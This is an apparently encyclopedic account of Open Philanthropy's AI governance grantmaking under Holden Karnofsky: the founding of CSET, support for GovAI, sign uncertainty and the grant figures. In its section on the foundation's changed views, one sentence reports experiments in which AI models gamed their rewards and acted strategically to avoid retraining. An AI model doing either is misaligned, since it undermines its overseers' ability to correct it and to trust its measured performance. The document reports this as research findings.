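# Holden Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy's Funding of AI Governance: CSET, GovAI and the Case for Policy Expertise

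## Why Karnofsky's foundation paid for AI policy expertise

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy and ran it, alone or jointly, until 2023. Its staff research where donations might do the most good and recommend grants. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as it turned to advising more donors. By then it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

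Part of that money went to AI governance, the norms, policies, laws and institutions in companies and governments that shape how people develop and use AI. The largest governance grant, $55 million in 2019, paid to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Much smaller sums went to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford.

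Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator Karnofsky also co-founded. He was Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive until 2021, when Alexander Berger became co-CEO. Berger took global health, science and farm animal welfare, while Karnofsky continued to oversee grants on AI and biosecurity (*Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*). Karnofsky went on leave in March 2023, and that July he gave up the co-CEO post to become Director of AI Strategy (Karnofsky 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*). Berger credits him with leading the foundation to put much more weight on global catastrophic risks than it had at first (Berger 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*).

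He left the staff on April 29, 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that he was leaving because he no longer did much grantmaking and outsiders were confused about this, which mattered more because he was married to the president of a major AI company. He kept his board seat, at least for the time being. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic, where he works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more capable models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

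A staff member called the grant investigator looked into each proposal, discussed it with the applicant, and took the case to senior colleagues, according to Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far*. (Open Philanthropy speaks of "recommending" grants because most of its money passed through a donor-advised fund, whose host organization legally makes the final decision.) In 2017, Karnofsky and Tuna signed off on grants. Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, described their 50/40/10 rule: they wanted to understand and feel excited about at least half of a program officer's grants, to see how another 40 percent might look exciting with more context, and to defer entirely on the last 10 percent, as long as the possible damage was manageable.

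Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists Luke Muehlhauser as the investigator for the CSET grant. If the 2017 arrangement still held in January 2019, Karnofsky and Tuna gave the final approval. The reasoning behind the governance grants is therefore mostly in what Karnofsky wrote in 2016 and Muehlhauser wrote in 2020.

### The 2016 case

Karnofsky's general approach to giving allowed for long shots. In *Hits-based Giving*, which Open Philanthropy published in April 2016, he wrote that the foundation was open to funding work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough, and that a few very large successes would make up for many failed grants.

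A month later Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described what a very large success might concern. He introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more concrete version, which any one of these would satisfy:

- systems that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition
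- systems that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half its wages, as of 2016, at roughly the cost of human labor
- an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself became the main driver of such a transition

The definition is about effects, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He was moderately confident in that figure, and highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more. He admitted that the evidence was thin. The survey of AI researchers that he thought most useful implied a 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean), but he suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought. He learned little from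 trends in computing power. He relied more on long technical discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three early-career researchers who were also his friends, and warned that they were not a representative sample.

The foundation judged every cause by three criteria: importance (how many are affected, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and tractability (how much additional funding could achieve). Karnofsky applied each criterion to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

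On importance, Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole, but he worried about misuse and accidents. AI could speed up the development of some enormously powerful technology, which authoritarians or terrorists could then get hold of. Accidents could happen because a capable system pursues the goal its programmers wrote down, which may differ from the one they intended, and the difference may show up only in complex real situations after the system has passed its tests. Institutions racing each other to deploy might also skip precautions. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely, since he expected people to take measures against it. He gave lower priority to job losses and inequality, which he expected to arrive gradually and do less extreme damage. Even after discounting for the 10 percent figure, he judged the stakes higher than in any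 area of US policy the foundation had looked at.

In 2016 it was easy to argue that AI risk was neglected. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants, and two of the few institutes in the field, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each ran on about $1 million a year, according to Coefficient Giving's early cause report on AI risk. Karnofsky saw a particular gap in policy. He wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to consider different scenarios for transformative AI and how governments, companies and individual researchers should react in each. They would also work with machine learning researchers to identify which signs would show a scenario becoming more likely. They could start with nearer-term questions, such as the misuse of drones and surveillance.

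Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been tractability. He thought transformative AI might be more than a century away and that work on it might be futile. He changed his mind partly because he had come across technical problems worth working on, and partly because he thought philanthropy was good for supporting a field steadily for decades while it grows. Even if the first studies turned out to be useless, the field would still have more people who had thought hard about the problem.

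Policy work could also backfire. Karnofsky's impression was that government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or worse, because it would slow down systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good, or push research underground or abroad. The foundation's money might hasten such regulation, because people paid to think about misuse have every incentive to draw attention to it, and that attention attracts lawmakers.

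Karnofsky answered that AI risk had already received enough publicity, some of it exaggerated, to make premature regulation a real possibility whatever Open Philanthropy did. In that situation, he thought, credible public analysis of whether and when governments should intervene would probably improve their decisions, even if its only conclusion for the foreseeable future was that they should not.

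This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the incentive he had just described. He is in effect arguing that the discussion would be worse without the analysts. For a particular grant, that depends on whether the recipients stay careful once they have an audience, which is hard for a funder to check in advance. Open Philanthropy raised the same worry about CSET three years later, and trusted the center to be cautious.

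Karnofsky and his colleagues sought criticism from 35 AI researchers outside their circle, making a special effort to reach skeptics, and 25 agreed to talk. Most of those 25 seemed broadly supportive, but most had also given the subject little thought, and a few prominent researchers who might have been the harshest critics declined. Karnofsky still listed the "echo chamber" of close advisers and fellow effective altruists among his reservations.

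### Sign uncertainty

Four years later, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser explained how the foundation chose among governance grants. He began with the precedent of the Nunn-Lugar Act. When the Soviet Union started to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force whose report, by Ash Carter and others, warned of what might happen to the weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his coauthors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the two senators introduced the bill that became the act, which Carter had helped draft. By 2013 the resulting program had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

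This is close to the ideal hit for a funder of policy research, with a modest grant followed by a good report, a meeting and a law. Muehlhauser used it only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, and said he was not likening AI to loose nuclear weapons. Even so, it is one case, picked because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often such grants work. In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's post, Carter and William Perry recall that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter came to brief them, so the report may have sped up or improved a law that was on its way anyway.

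The senators also knew that fewer unguarded warheads would be better. With AI, Muehlhauser often could not tell which outcomes would be better. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might favor development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might help, because economic growth makes politics less of a fight over who gets what, or it might hurt, because it leaves less time to prepare. He called this "sign uncertainty," meaning uncertainty about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, which is separate from whether the goal can be reached.

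He worked out in a footnote what it does to the value of a grant. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of producing nothing:

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit

Now take 20 of the 60 points for "nothing" and turn them into a harm of 100 units:

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit

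A large benefit is still twice as likely as a large harm, but the possible harm cancels half the expected benefit, so each unit of good costs twice as much. That alone can push a grant's return below what the foundation wants.

The same arithmetic shows how a funder who practices hits-based giving can tolerate grants that achieve nothing but still worry that regulation could backfire. A grant with a 10 percent chance of producing 400 units of value and a 90 percent chance of producing nothing also has an expected value of 40 units, despite its high failure rate. If 5 of those 90 percentage points instead carried a harm of 400 units, the expected value would fall by half, to 20 units.

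It also explains the preference for research, advice and training over campaigns for a set policy. If a law is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, a successful campaign for it has an expected value of zero. If a study could first establish which it would do, the campaign would go ahead only in the good case, and the expected value would rise to 50 units, minus the cost of the study. Training works in a similar way, since people who understand the subject can change their minds about a policy, whereas money spent on a campaign is tied to the policy it promotes.

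The case for studying first holds only if research can settle the question and waiting does little harm. Research may well not settle it for a technology that does not exist yet, and if transformative AI arrives early, a government that is still commissioning research may have missed its chance to act. It is also uncertain whether advice does good or harm, since briefing security officials on AI could make them more careful or could make them race. Muehlhauser conceded in another footnote that some uncertainty of this sort typically remained even about the work he found most helpful.

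The foundation's governance money went to four kinds of work:

- research into how AI may develop and which intermediate goals would help, for example at GovAI
- research and advocacy for the few goals the foundation had come to favor, such as better methods for assuring that advanced AI systems are reliable
- field-building, meaning scholarships, career advice and institutions that bring capable people into the subject
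- training and advice for governments and companies, for example through CSET and the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute that ran AI seminars for congressional staff

So the foundation was always open to advocacy, but only for goals where it thought it knew whether the effect would be good or bad. In 2020 Muehlhauser had no concrete list of such goals because his views on them were still shifting.

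### The grants from 2015 to 2020

Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that the foundation had made at least partly for the sake of AI governance, with a guess at how much of each one supported governance as opposed to the recipient's other work. Sorted by year, they look like this:

| Year | Over 90% governance | 35–90% | Under 35% | All grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2016 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
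| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2020 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Total | 22 | 4 | 11 | 37 |

The recipients fit this reasoning. Of the 22 grants in the "over 90%" column, 17 went to universities or to policy research institutes such as RAND, the Wilson Center and the Center for a New American Security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, appears once, in 2016, in the middle column.

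The number of grants in a year is a poor guide to the amount of money given, since 2019 had relatively few grants but included the $55 million for CSET. The jump in 2020 is also weak evidence of a change in strategy, because Muehlhauser attributed year-to-year swings to staff time and to which opportunities happened to turn up.

### From keeping options open to naming bills

Karnofsky stayed wary of legislation for a long time. In February 2023 he wrote *How major governments can help with the most important century* for his blog, Cold Takes, and said he was nervous about most of the ways governments might get involved. Governments find it much harder than companies to drop a rule that has stopped making sense, so he preferred them to keep their options open. He also feared that officials would think mainly about building powerful AI before other countries did. His first suggestion was that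 governments avoid premature action, including research that makes AI more capable. His second was that they build up staff who take the largest risks seriously, much like the policy expertise he had wanted in 2016, but inside government. He also wanted better intelligence on the state of AI in other countries, partly so that nobody would start racing against a rival that was far behind.

He was more willing to be specific about companies. *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* explains that he took leave to work on safety standards that AI companies would at first enforce on themselves and that governments might enforce later. He developed this idea at the Carnegie Endowment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, a developer agrees in advance to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. This partly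 eases the old worry about acting too early, because the burdensome part of the rule applies only once the capability appears, but it requires tests good enough to detect that. By July 2025 he was at Anthropic, and his conversation with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, included the idea that a company can try out policies that regulators could later make mandatory.

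In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser's questions about regulation and speed, and explain that the foundation made its early grants for academic research, new institutions and training because it did not know the answers. They then list what had changed. AI had advanced so fast that the 2016 estimate, bold at the time, now looked accurate or even conservative. The heads of the leading AI companies had called catastrophic risk from AI a global priority. Experiments had begun to show models gaming their rewards and acting strategically to avoid retraining. Governments, above all in the United States and China, had started to compete over AI.

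They conclude that governments have many policy levers they "can and should use right now." The work they find valuable includes two legislative proposals to make large AI developers adopt certain safety and security practices, the bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in Congress and California's SB 53. They add that the foundation has funded only some of the work on that list, so a bill's inclusion doesn't show that the foundation funded work on it.

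Some of the 2016 caution remains. Berger and Oehlsen want regulation proportionate to the risk, often find rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive, and are typically skeptical of rules that would do little about the worst cases. They also defend funding people who disagree. The foundation had funded one group that found language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens and another, at RAND, that found then-current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack.

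The four changes are good evidence that the risks are nearer and better documented than they were in 2020. They are less direct evidence about whether any given law would do more good than harm. Muehlhauser had asked whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would favor countries with lower safety standards. Berger and Oehlsen don't answer this directly, though they have more reason than he did to want an answer, because they also think it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries.

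## The $55 million grant that founded CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for CSET. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019) announced the grant on February 28, the same day Georgetown did. CSET would start with AI and might take up other technologies later.

CSET's director was Jason Matheny, who had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organization of the US intelligence agencies. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy asked defense, intelligence and policy leaders about him in confidence and concluded that they respected him. It also believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. He had spent years in global health and co-founded New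 Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on cultured meat.

Most of the founding team knew Washington well. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, and William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology. Others came from the Pentagon, the military appeals court and Georgetown's own faculty. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy before moving to Beijing to study Chinese AI as an affiliate of GovAI. With a former employee on the team, Open Philanthropy knew more than most funders about what it was paying for, but was also a less detached judge of the results.

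CSET had three goals. It would assess how key technologies were developing, especially in the countries US policymakers watch most closely. It would write reports and briefings that gave those policymakers practical options. And it would prepare staff, students and faculty for policy jobs.

### The argument for the grant

Open Philanthropy expected that if AI kept advancing quickly, people would increasingly call on governments to act. A large funding decision or a new rule could then do a lot of good or harm, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. So the foundation wanted advisers in place before those decisions came up.

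It also thought that security officials had a particular blind spot, which Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had described in the Center for a New American Security's *Technology Roulette* (2018). Danzig accepted that the US military has strong reasons to want better technology than its adversaries, but denied that having it makes the country safe. He argued that superior weapons deter attacks but don't prevent accidents. When complex, opaque and novel systems interact, they will produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which come from the whole system and can't be found in any single part. His example of an emergent effect was the First World War, which he saw as a consequence of how armies had adapted to new technology. Other countries soon copy each invention, often with lower safety standards, so the faster the United States innovates, the more of these systems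 can go wrong. He thought that keeping "humans in the loop" would help little, and less over time.

Danzig wanted the military to plan for accidents, design systems that fail gracefully, and work with its opponents on shared controls, reporting systems and treaties. Open Philanthropy applied this argument to advanced AI and counted accidents and emergent effects among the most important risks, including arms races and first strikes by a country that fears losing its weapons if it waits. An official who cared only about staying ahead could make all of these risks worse, but good advice might prevent that.

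The argument is plausible, but it gives no estimate of how large the benefit would be. Danzig himself wrote that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. The argument also depends on officials racing because they haven't thought enough about accidents. Some may understand the danger but fear a rival's lead more, and a better briefing would do little to change their minds. Open Philanthropy was also not a neutral reader of the report, because it had paid for outreach about it.

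The foundation called the grant the best chance it could expect for some time to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of, and an excellent bet by the standards of hits-based giving. It also listed four reservations:

- It might be too early to give policymakers useful advice about advanced AI.
- By drawing attention to AI and security, CSET might bring on premature regulation.
- Much of the case for the grant rested on Matheny, and if he left, the foundation would have to reconsider its support.
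- A new organization would face serious difficulties, many of which nobody would see coming.

### Matheny's departure and the later grants

Matheny stayed for about two years. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million in general support and still named him as CSET's leader. In March he left for three White House posts in technology and national security, according to CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*. CSET reported that Murdick became interim director. In August Open Philanthropy recommended a further $38.92 million over three years.

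The August grant was smaller in total than the founding grant but larger per year, at about $13 million compared with $11 million. It also added to the founding grant, which still had more than two years left. So as far as outsiders can tell, Matheny's departure did not reduce CSET's support.

It is harder to tell whether Open Philanthropy really reconsidered. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* describes the grant in only a few sentences and doesn't mention Matheny. The foundation had five months for a private review, and the renewal doesn't rule one out. It had some reason to trust Murdick, who had also worked at IARPA and belonged to the founding team it had praised. Matheny's move was also in one sense a success, since CSET existed partly to prepare people for government. Still, the foundation had said publicly in 2019 that his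 departure would lead it to reconsider. A few sentences explaining its decision would have let outsiders judge whether it had overestimated how much depended on him.

Published totals for the foundation's support differ, mainly because some of them leave out a grant. There were four:

| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | five years | starting CSET |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | not given | general support |
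| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | three years | general support |
| August 2021 | $3,330,000 | three years | biosecurity research |
| Total | $105,250,000 | | |

In August 2021 CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, for a total of more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025. The increase is about $3 million more than the general support grant, and the difference is almost certainly the biosecurity grant, which Open Philanthropy recommended for a study of dual-use research, meaning biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates both grants to August 2021, and they total $42.25 million.

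The foundation's three AI grants total $101.92 million. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts the foundation's support between 2019 and 2021 at $97 million. That matches the founding grant plus CSET's $42 million, so the reporter probably missed the $8 million from January 2021.

### What CSET produced

By August 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Two years later, it had 63 full-time staff and more than 250 reports, according to its annual report, *CSET at Five* (2023). In 2023, its staff gave more than 300 briefings and testified eight times. In an appeal to donors, CSET counted 93 publications, 20 events and 200 briefings for 2024, while its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports more than 80 pieces of analysis and dozens of translations. CSET doesn't use the same categories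 every time, so the apparent drop in briefings after 2023 may not be real.

Much of CSET's work consists of collecting material that officials would struggle to find or read themselves. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 foreign documents, most of them Chinese, and made 192 of the translations public. For one of its best-known recent studies, researchers went through nearly 3,000 AI-related awards in the Chinese military's contracting records and found newer vendors alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports.

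Counts like these show that CSET was busy and that officials kept agreeing to meet its staff, but not whether the briefings changed anyone's decisions or made them better. CSET also compiled the figures itself, sometimes while seeking funding.

Citations are somewhat better evidence, because they show that somebody used the research. In 2021 CSET listed citations of its work in reports by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI. The commission is the weakest example, since Matheny was one of its commissioners while he ran CSET. CSET also says that its early research on semiconductors helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidized American chip production, though only the people who wrote the law could confirm that.

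### Was it too early?

CSET got around much of the first reservation by working on things it could already measure, such as chip supply chains, the movement of skilled workers and Chinese military purchases. Some of this work was well timed. CSET published a paper on why AI chips matter about a year before the pandemic chip shortages became major news, and its study of automated disinformation came out in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT. According to Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser in 2020 listed CSET's newsletter, policy.ai, among work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, though he presumed that each item had helped only a very little.

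CSET's judgments about the direction of AI look less reliable. It reported early on that the trend toward ever more computing power was slowing, and it later surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and summed up the result as "the main resource is the human." In 2023 it still presented these findings as an answer to the popular belief that progress depends on computing power. Berger and Oehlsen note that spending on AI data centers passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 figure, and they expected it to rise much further. This doesn't refute CSET, because growth can slow while spending still rises. But an official who had concluded that computing power was becoming less important would have been badly prepared for this increase.

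Transformative AI, the foundation's main concern, took up a modest part of CSET's work. Its four most widely read pieces in 2024 were about how language models work, the US Army's use of AI, Chinese views on AI in war, and Huawei's chips. A side program, Foundational Research Grants, came closer by funding technical research on questions such as how to make sure that general-purpose AI systems do what their makers intend. In 2024 one grantee, the nonprofit OpenMined, arranged a test between Anthropic and the UK government, using software that lets outsiders examine a company's models without exposing its secrets. In summer 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research. So CSET's advice was not premature on the subjects it mostly chose. But it seldom tried to advise on transformative AI, so it remains unclear whether it could have done so well in 2019.

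There has so far been little sign of the premature regulation that was feared. CSET's *Funding Policy* states that the center does not advocate for policies, although its publications may include a researcher's view of what would promote security. In 2024 its governance team worked on how agencies could address AI safety under existing laws, which is cautious advice. Three CSET researchers came closer to advocacy in a 2025 opinion piece in The Hill, published when Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI rules. They argued that the moratorium would stifle innovation and endanger national security. By then Open Philanthropy had itself come to want governments to act, so it is unlikely to have considered this premature.

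Much of CSET's work concerns competition with China, which is a more serious problem for the 2019 argument. The foundation had complained that officials were fixated on superiority, and in 2025 CSET called its first spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition." CSET did take up Danzig's concerns in its research. One of its five lines of research in 2023 covered AI accidents and failures, and in 2024 it studied automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. But assessing foreign technology had been one of CSET's goals from the start, and such assessments can calm a race or speed it up. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* described large obstacles to Beijing's military plans, which gives American officials less reason to hurry. Another CSET team gave them more reason to hurry when it warned in 2025 that China was aggressively pursuing artificial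 general intelligence and could threaten American leadership. Both assessments may be accurate, but it is hard to know which had more effect on readers, and this is the same sign uncertainty that Muehlhauser had described.

### Money, independence and leadership since 2021

CSET also faced a legal difficulty that nobody had predicted. Anna Puglisi, a former senior fellow, said the Chinese genomics company BGI had threatened to sue her for libel over a report she wrote at CSET. According to the wiki article *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Georgetown at first refused to cover her legal costs. After she testified about the threats, the university said it stood behind the report and would defend its authors. The first refusal matters for a center whose staff write about powerful foreign companies, because researchers who expect to face such a lawsuit alone may choose safer subjects.

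CSET's eventual dependence on one donor was easier to foresee. In 2023 it listed Open Philanthropy as its only donor of $100 million or more, and no other donor had given more than $6 million. Some of the others had started giving early. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's program on AI and cybersecurity. Murdick promised in the 2023 report that the center would diversify its funding, and in late 2024 he publicly asked readers who found its work useful to contribute.

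The August 2021 grants appear to be the last that the foundation made to CSET. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is on the list of 2025 donors. The largest donors that year were Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, which each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, the Hewlett Foundation and two others each gave between $100,000 and $1million, and companies including Apple, the chipmaker Nvidia and the defense contractor Leidos gave smaller amounts. Danzig also gave. The minimum amounts for all the 2025 gifts add up to about $2.4 million, while the foundation's four grants averaged about $15 million a year from 2019 to 2025. The real 2025 total could be much higher because the top band, $1 million or more, has no upper limit, but CSET would need very large gifts from Falls or Google.org to replace the foundation's funding.

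The change of donors also raises different concerns about CSET's independence. Murdick said in 2021 that Open Philanthropy's money let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term projects. That is an advantage of general support, but a center that relies on one funder has a reason not to displease it. CSET now depends less on any one donor, but several of its donors sell products that it studies. Nvidia, which gave less than $15,000, makes chips whose export to China is one of CSET's main subjects.

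Under its funding policy, CSET accepts money only from donors who respect its intellectual independence, and it sets its agenda from policymakers' questions and its staff's ideas. Employees must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work. CSET records these in an internal register, reviews them regularly, and can add a disclosure to a report or take someone off a project. These rules are sensible for staff conflicts of interest but offer less protection against donor pressure, for which CSET relies mostly on its general commitment to independence. Its public donor list has also become less informative, because it now lists Open Philanthropy under "$10,000,000+", which hides how dominant the funder's support was.

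Murdick led CSET until September 2, 2025, when Toner took over as interim executive director, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. She became the permanent director in June 2026. She used the change of leadership to review CSET's strategy. The center will continue to study the American and Chinese technology industries and the use of AI in national security, and will build ATLAS, a tool for mapping scientific research. Toner also plans to expand its work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI systems. In 2025 CSET set up an advisory board, whose members include Alan Estevez, a former Under Secretary of Commerce.

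## Support for GovAI and the training of researchers

GovAI is a think tank that studies how governments and companies can manage advanced AI and trains people to work on the subject. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded it at Yale in 2016 as a research group on the global politics of AI, much smaller in scale than CSET at its start. A successor, the Governance of AI Program, started at Oxford in 2017 within the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied global catastrophic risks. In 2018 the program became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

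GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because Dafoe had the chance of a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The university would not let him hold both posts, and the center's status there depended on his. GovAI told its supporters that it had already considered becoming a nonprofit, which would mean less administration, and that most of its members worked outside Oxford. Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, became acting director, and Dafoe became president, an advisory role. The center moved to London in April 2025 and ended that year with 40 full-time staff, according to GovAI (2026). It now also has an office in Washington.

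### The grants

Open Philanthropy first funded this work in July 2017. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* records $299,320 for Dafoe, which covered two research assistants, travel, conferences and some of his own costs in Oxford. In 2018 Open Philanthropy added £323,646, then worth about $430,000, for the same research at Oxford.

Open Philanthropy also funded GovAI through the Future of Humanity Institute. In July 2018 it recommended up to £13.4 million over three years for the institute, partly to hire and keep staff for the Governance of AI Program, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. It eventually committed about $12.25 million of this. Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35 percent of the award supported governance work, which would put GovAI's share below about $4.3 million. The share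 could have been far smaller, since the award also paid for biosecurity research and a large training program.

The main grants to GovAI itself were these:

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Karnofsky's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $450,000 | general support | chief executive |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | field-building, over two years | co-CEO |
| May 2023 | $1,500,000 | general support | on leave |
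| July 2024 | $1,500,000 | increase in the 2023 grant | off the staff |
| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | general support | off the staff |
| November 2024 | $1,000,000 | general support | off the staff |
| February 2025 | $3,436,820 | general support and field-building | off the staff |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | general support | off the staff |

Open Philanthropy first revised the amount of the 2023 grant in March 2024, when it listed the grant as $1.5 million. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* lists $3 million and dates the last change to July 2024, more than two months after Karnofsky left.

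Open Philanthropy also gave $50,532 for a workshop on computing power and $19,200 for a research assistant. Including these and the two grants for Dafoe, its grants total about $5.3 million while Karnofsky was on the staff and $11.2 million after he left. Both figures exclude money given through the Future of Humanity Institute. The second also excludes a May 2025 grant that Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* mentions without an amount. The June 2025 grant is the latest known, though Coefficient Giving may have made others in 2026.

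The foundation's three AI grants to CSET totaled about $102 million, all made while Karnofsky ran it alone or jointly. That is roughly 19 times what GovAI and Dafoe received directly in his time, and more than six times what they had received through June 2025. So Karnofsky's foundation kept GovAI going and helped it become independent, but most of the money for its later growth came from his successors.

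### How a committee set the 2020 grant

Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to GovAI was meant to support visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. The foundation decided on it very differently from its grant to CSET, for which it named one investigator, checked one leader's reputation in confidence and published its reservations. For the GovAI grant, it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and that the exact sum came from the combined judgments of a committee.

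The committee consisted of the foundation's staff and trusted outside advisers. Members read material from several organizations in the effective altruism community, discussed how much more money each could use, and voted individually on how to divide a fixed budget, including whether to save part of it. Each organization's grant was the average of the votes, according to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*.

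Suppose three members want to give an organization $0, $300,000 and $1,050,000. The average is $450,000. If each increase needed a majority, they would stop at $300,000. Averaging therefore lets one enthusiastic member raise a grant that the others doubt, which suits hits-based giving.

Open Philanthropy said it tried this because it had trouble judging the right size for these grants and felt that it was not overseeing the recipients closely enough, given how much of their funding it provided. It also warned that other donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations.

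If one committee member is too generous and another too strict, averaging their judgments partly cancels out the errors. But if they all overrate an organization because they know and like its staff, the average will be too high. The foundation described the members as "a small set of close-in people," so this was a real danger, and similar to the "echo chamber" that Karnofsky had worried about in 2016.

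The method seems proportionate for $450,000, since a full investigation like the one for CSET would have taken a lot of staff time for a small grant. The later grants are harder to assess. The foundation disbanded the committee in February 2022 and divided the committee's work between two teams. It then recommended grants of $2.5 million or more to GovAI with public explanations of only two or three sentences.

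### Research into which goals would help

Muehlhauser had named GovAI as a place where research might reduce sign uncertainty by showing which policy goals would help. GovAI's research agenda covered some of the right questions, such as when the state should intervene in AI and what might lead governments to treat it as a matter of national security. Around the time GovAI left Oxford, however, a staff member wrote that its policy work had "seldom passed judgment on whether there should be more or less regulation." This caution left open one of the main questions Open Philanthropy wanted to settle.

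GovAI's researchers have since become more willing to make recommendations. In 2025 Peter Wills described regulatory supervision of the leading AI developers as a potentially good way to manage risks while allowing innovation. Oliver Ritchie, Markus Anderljung and Tom Rachman proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for advanced AI in the United Kingdom.

Other research from that year supplied evidence for such decisions. Companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a government can't judge the risk from a test score alone. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti tried to use such test results to estimate the risk, with a simple model that combined historical cases, expert opinion and the rates of comparable events. He supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus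 as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. He estimated the harm at 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

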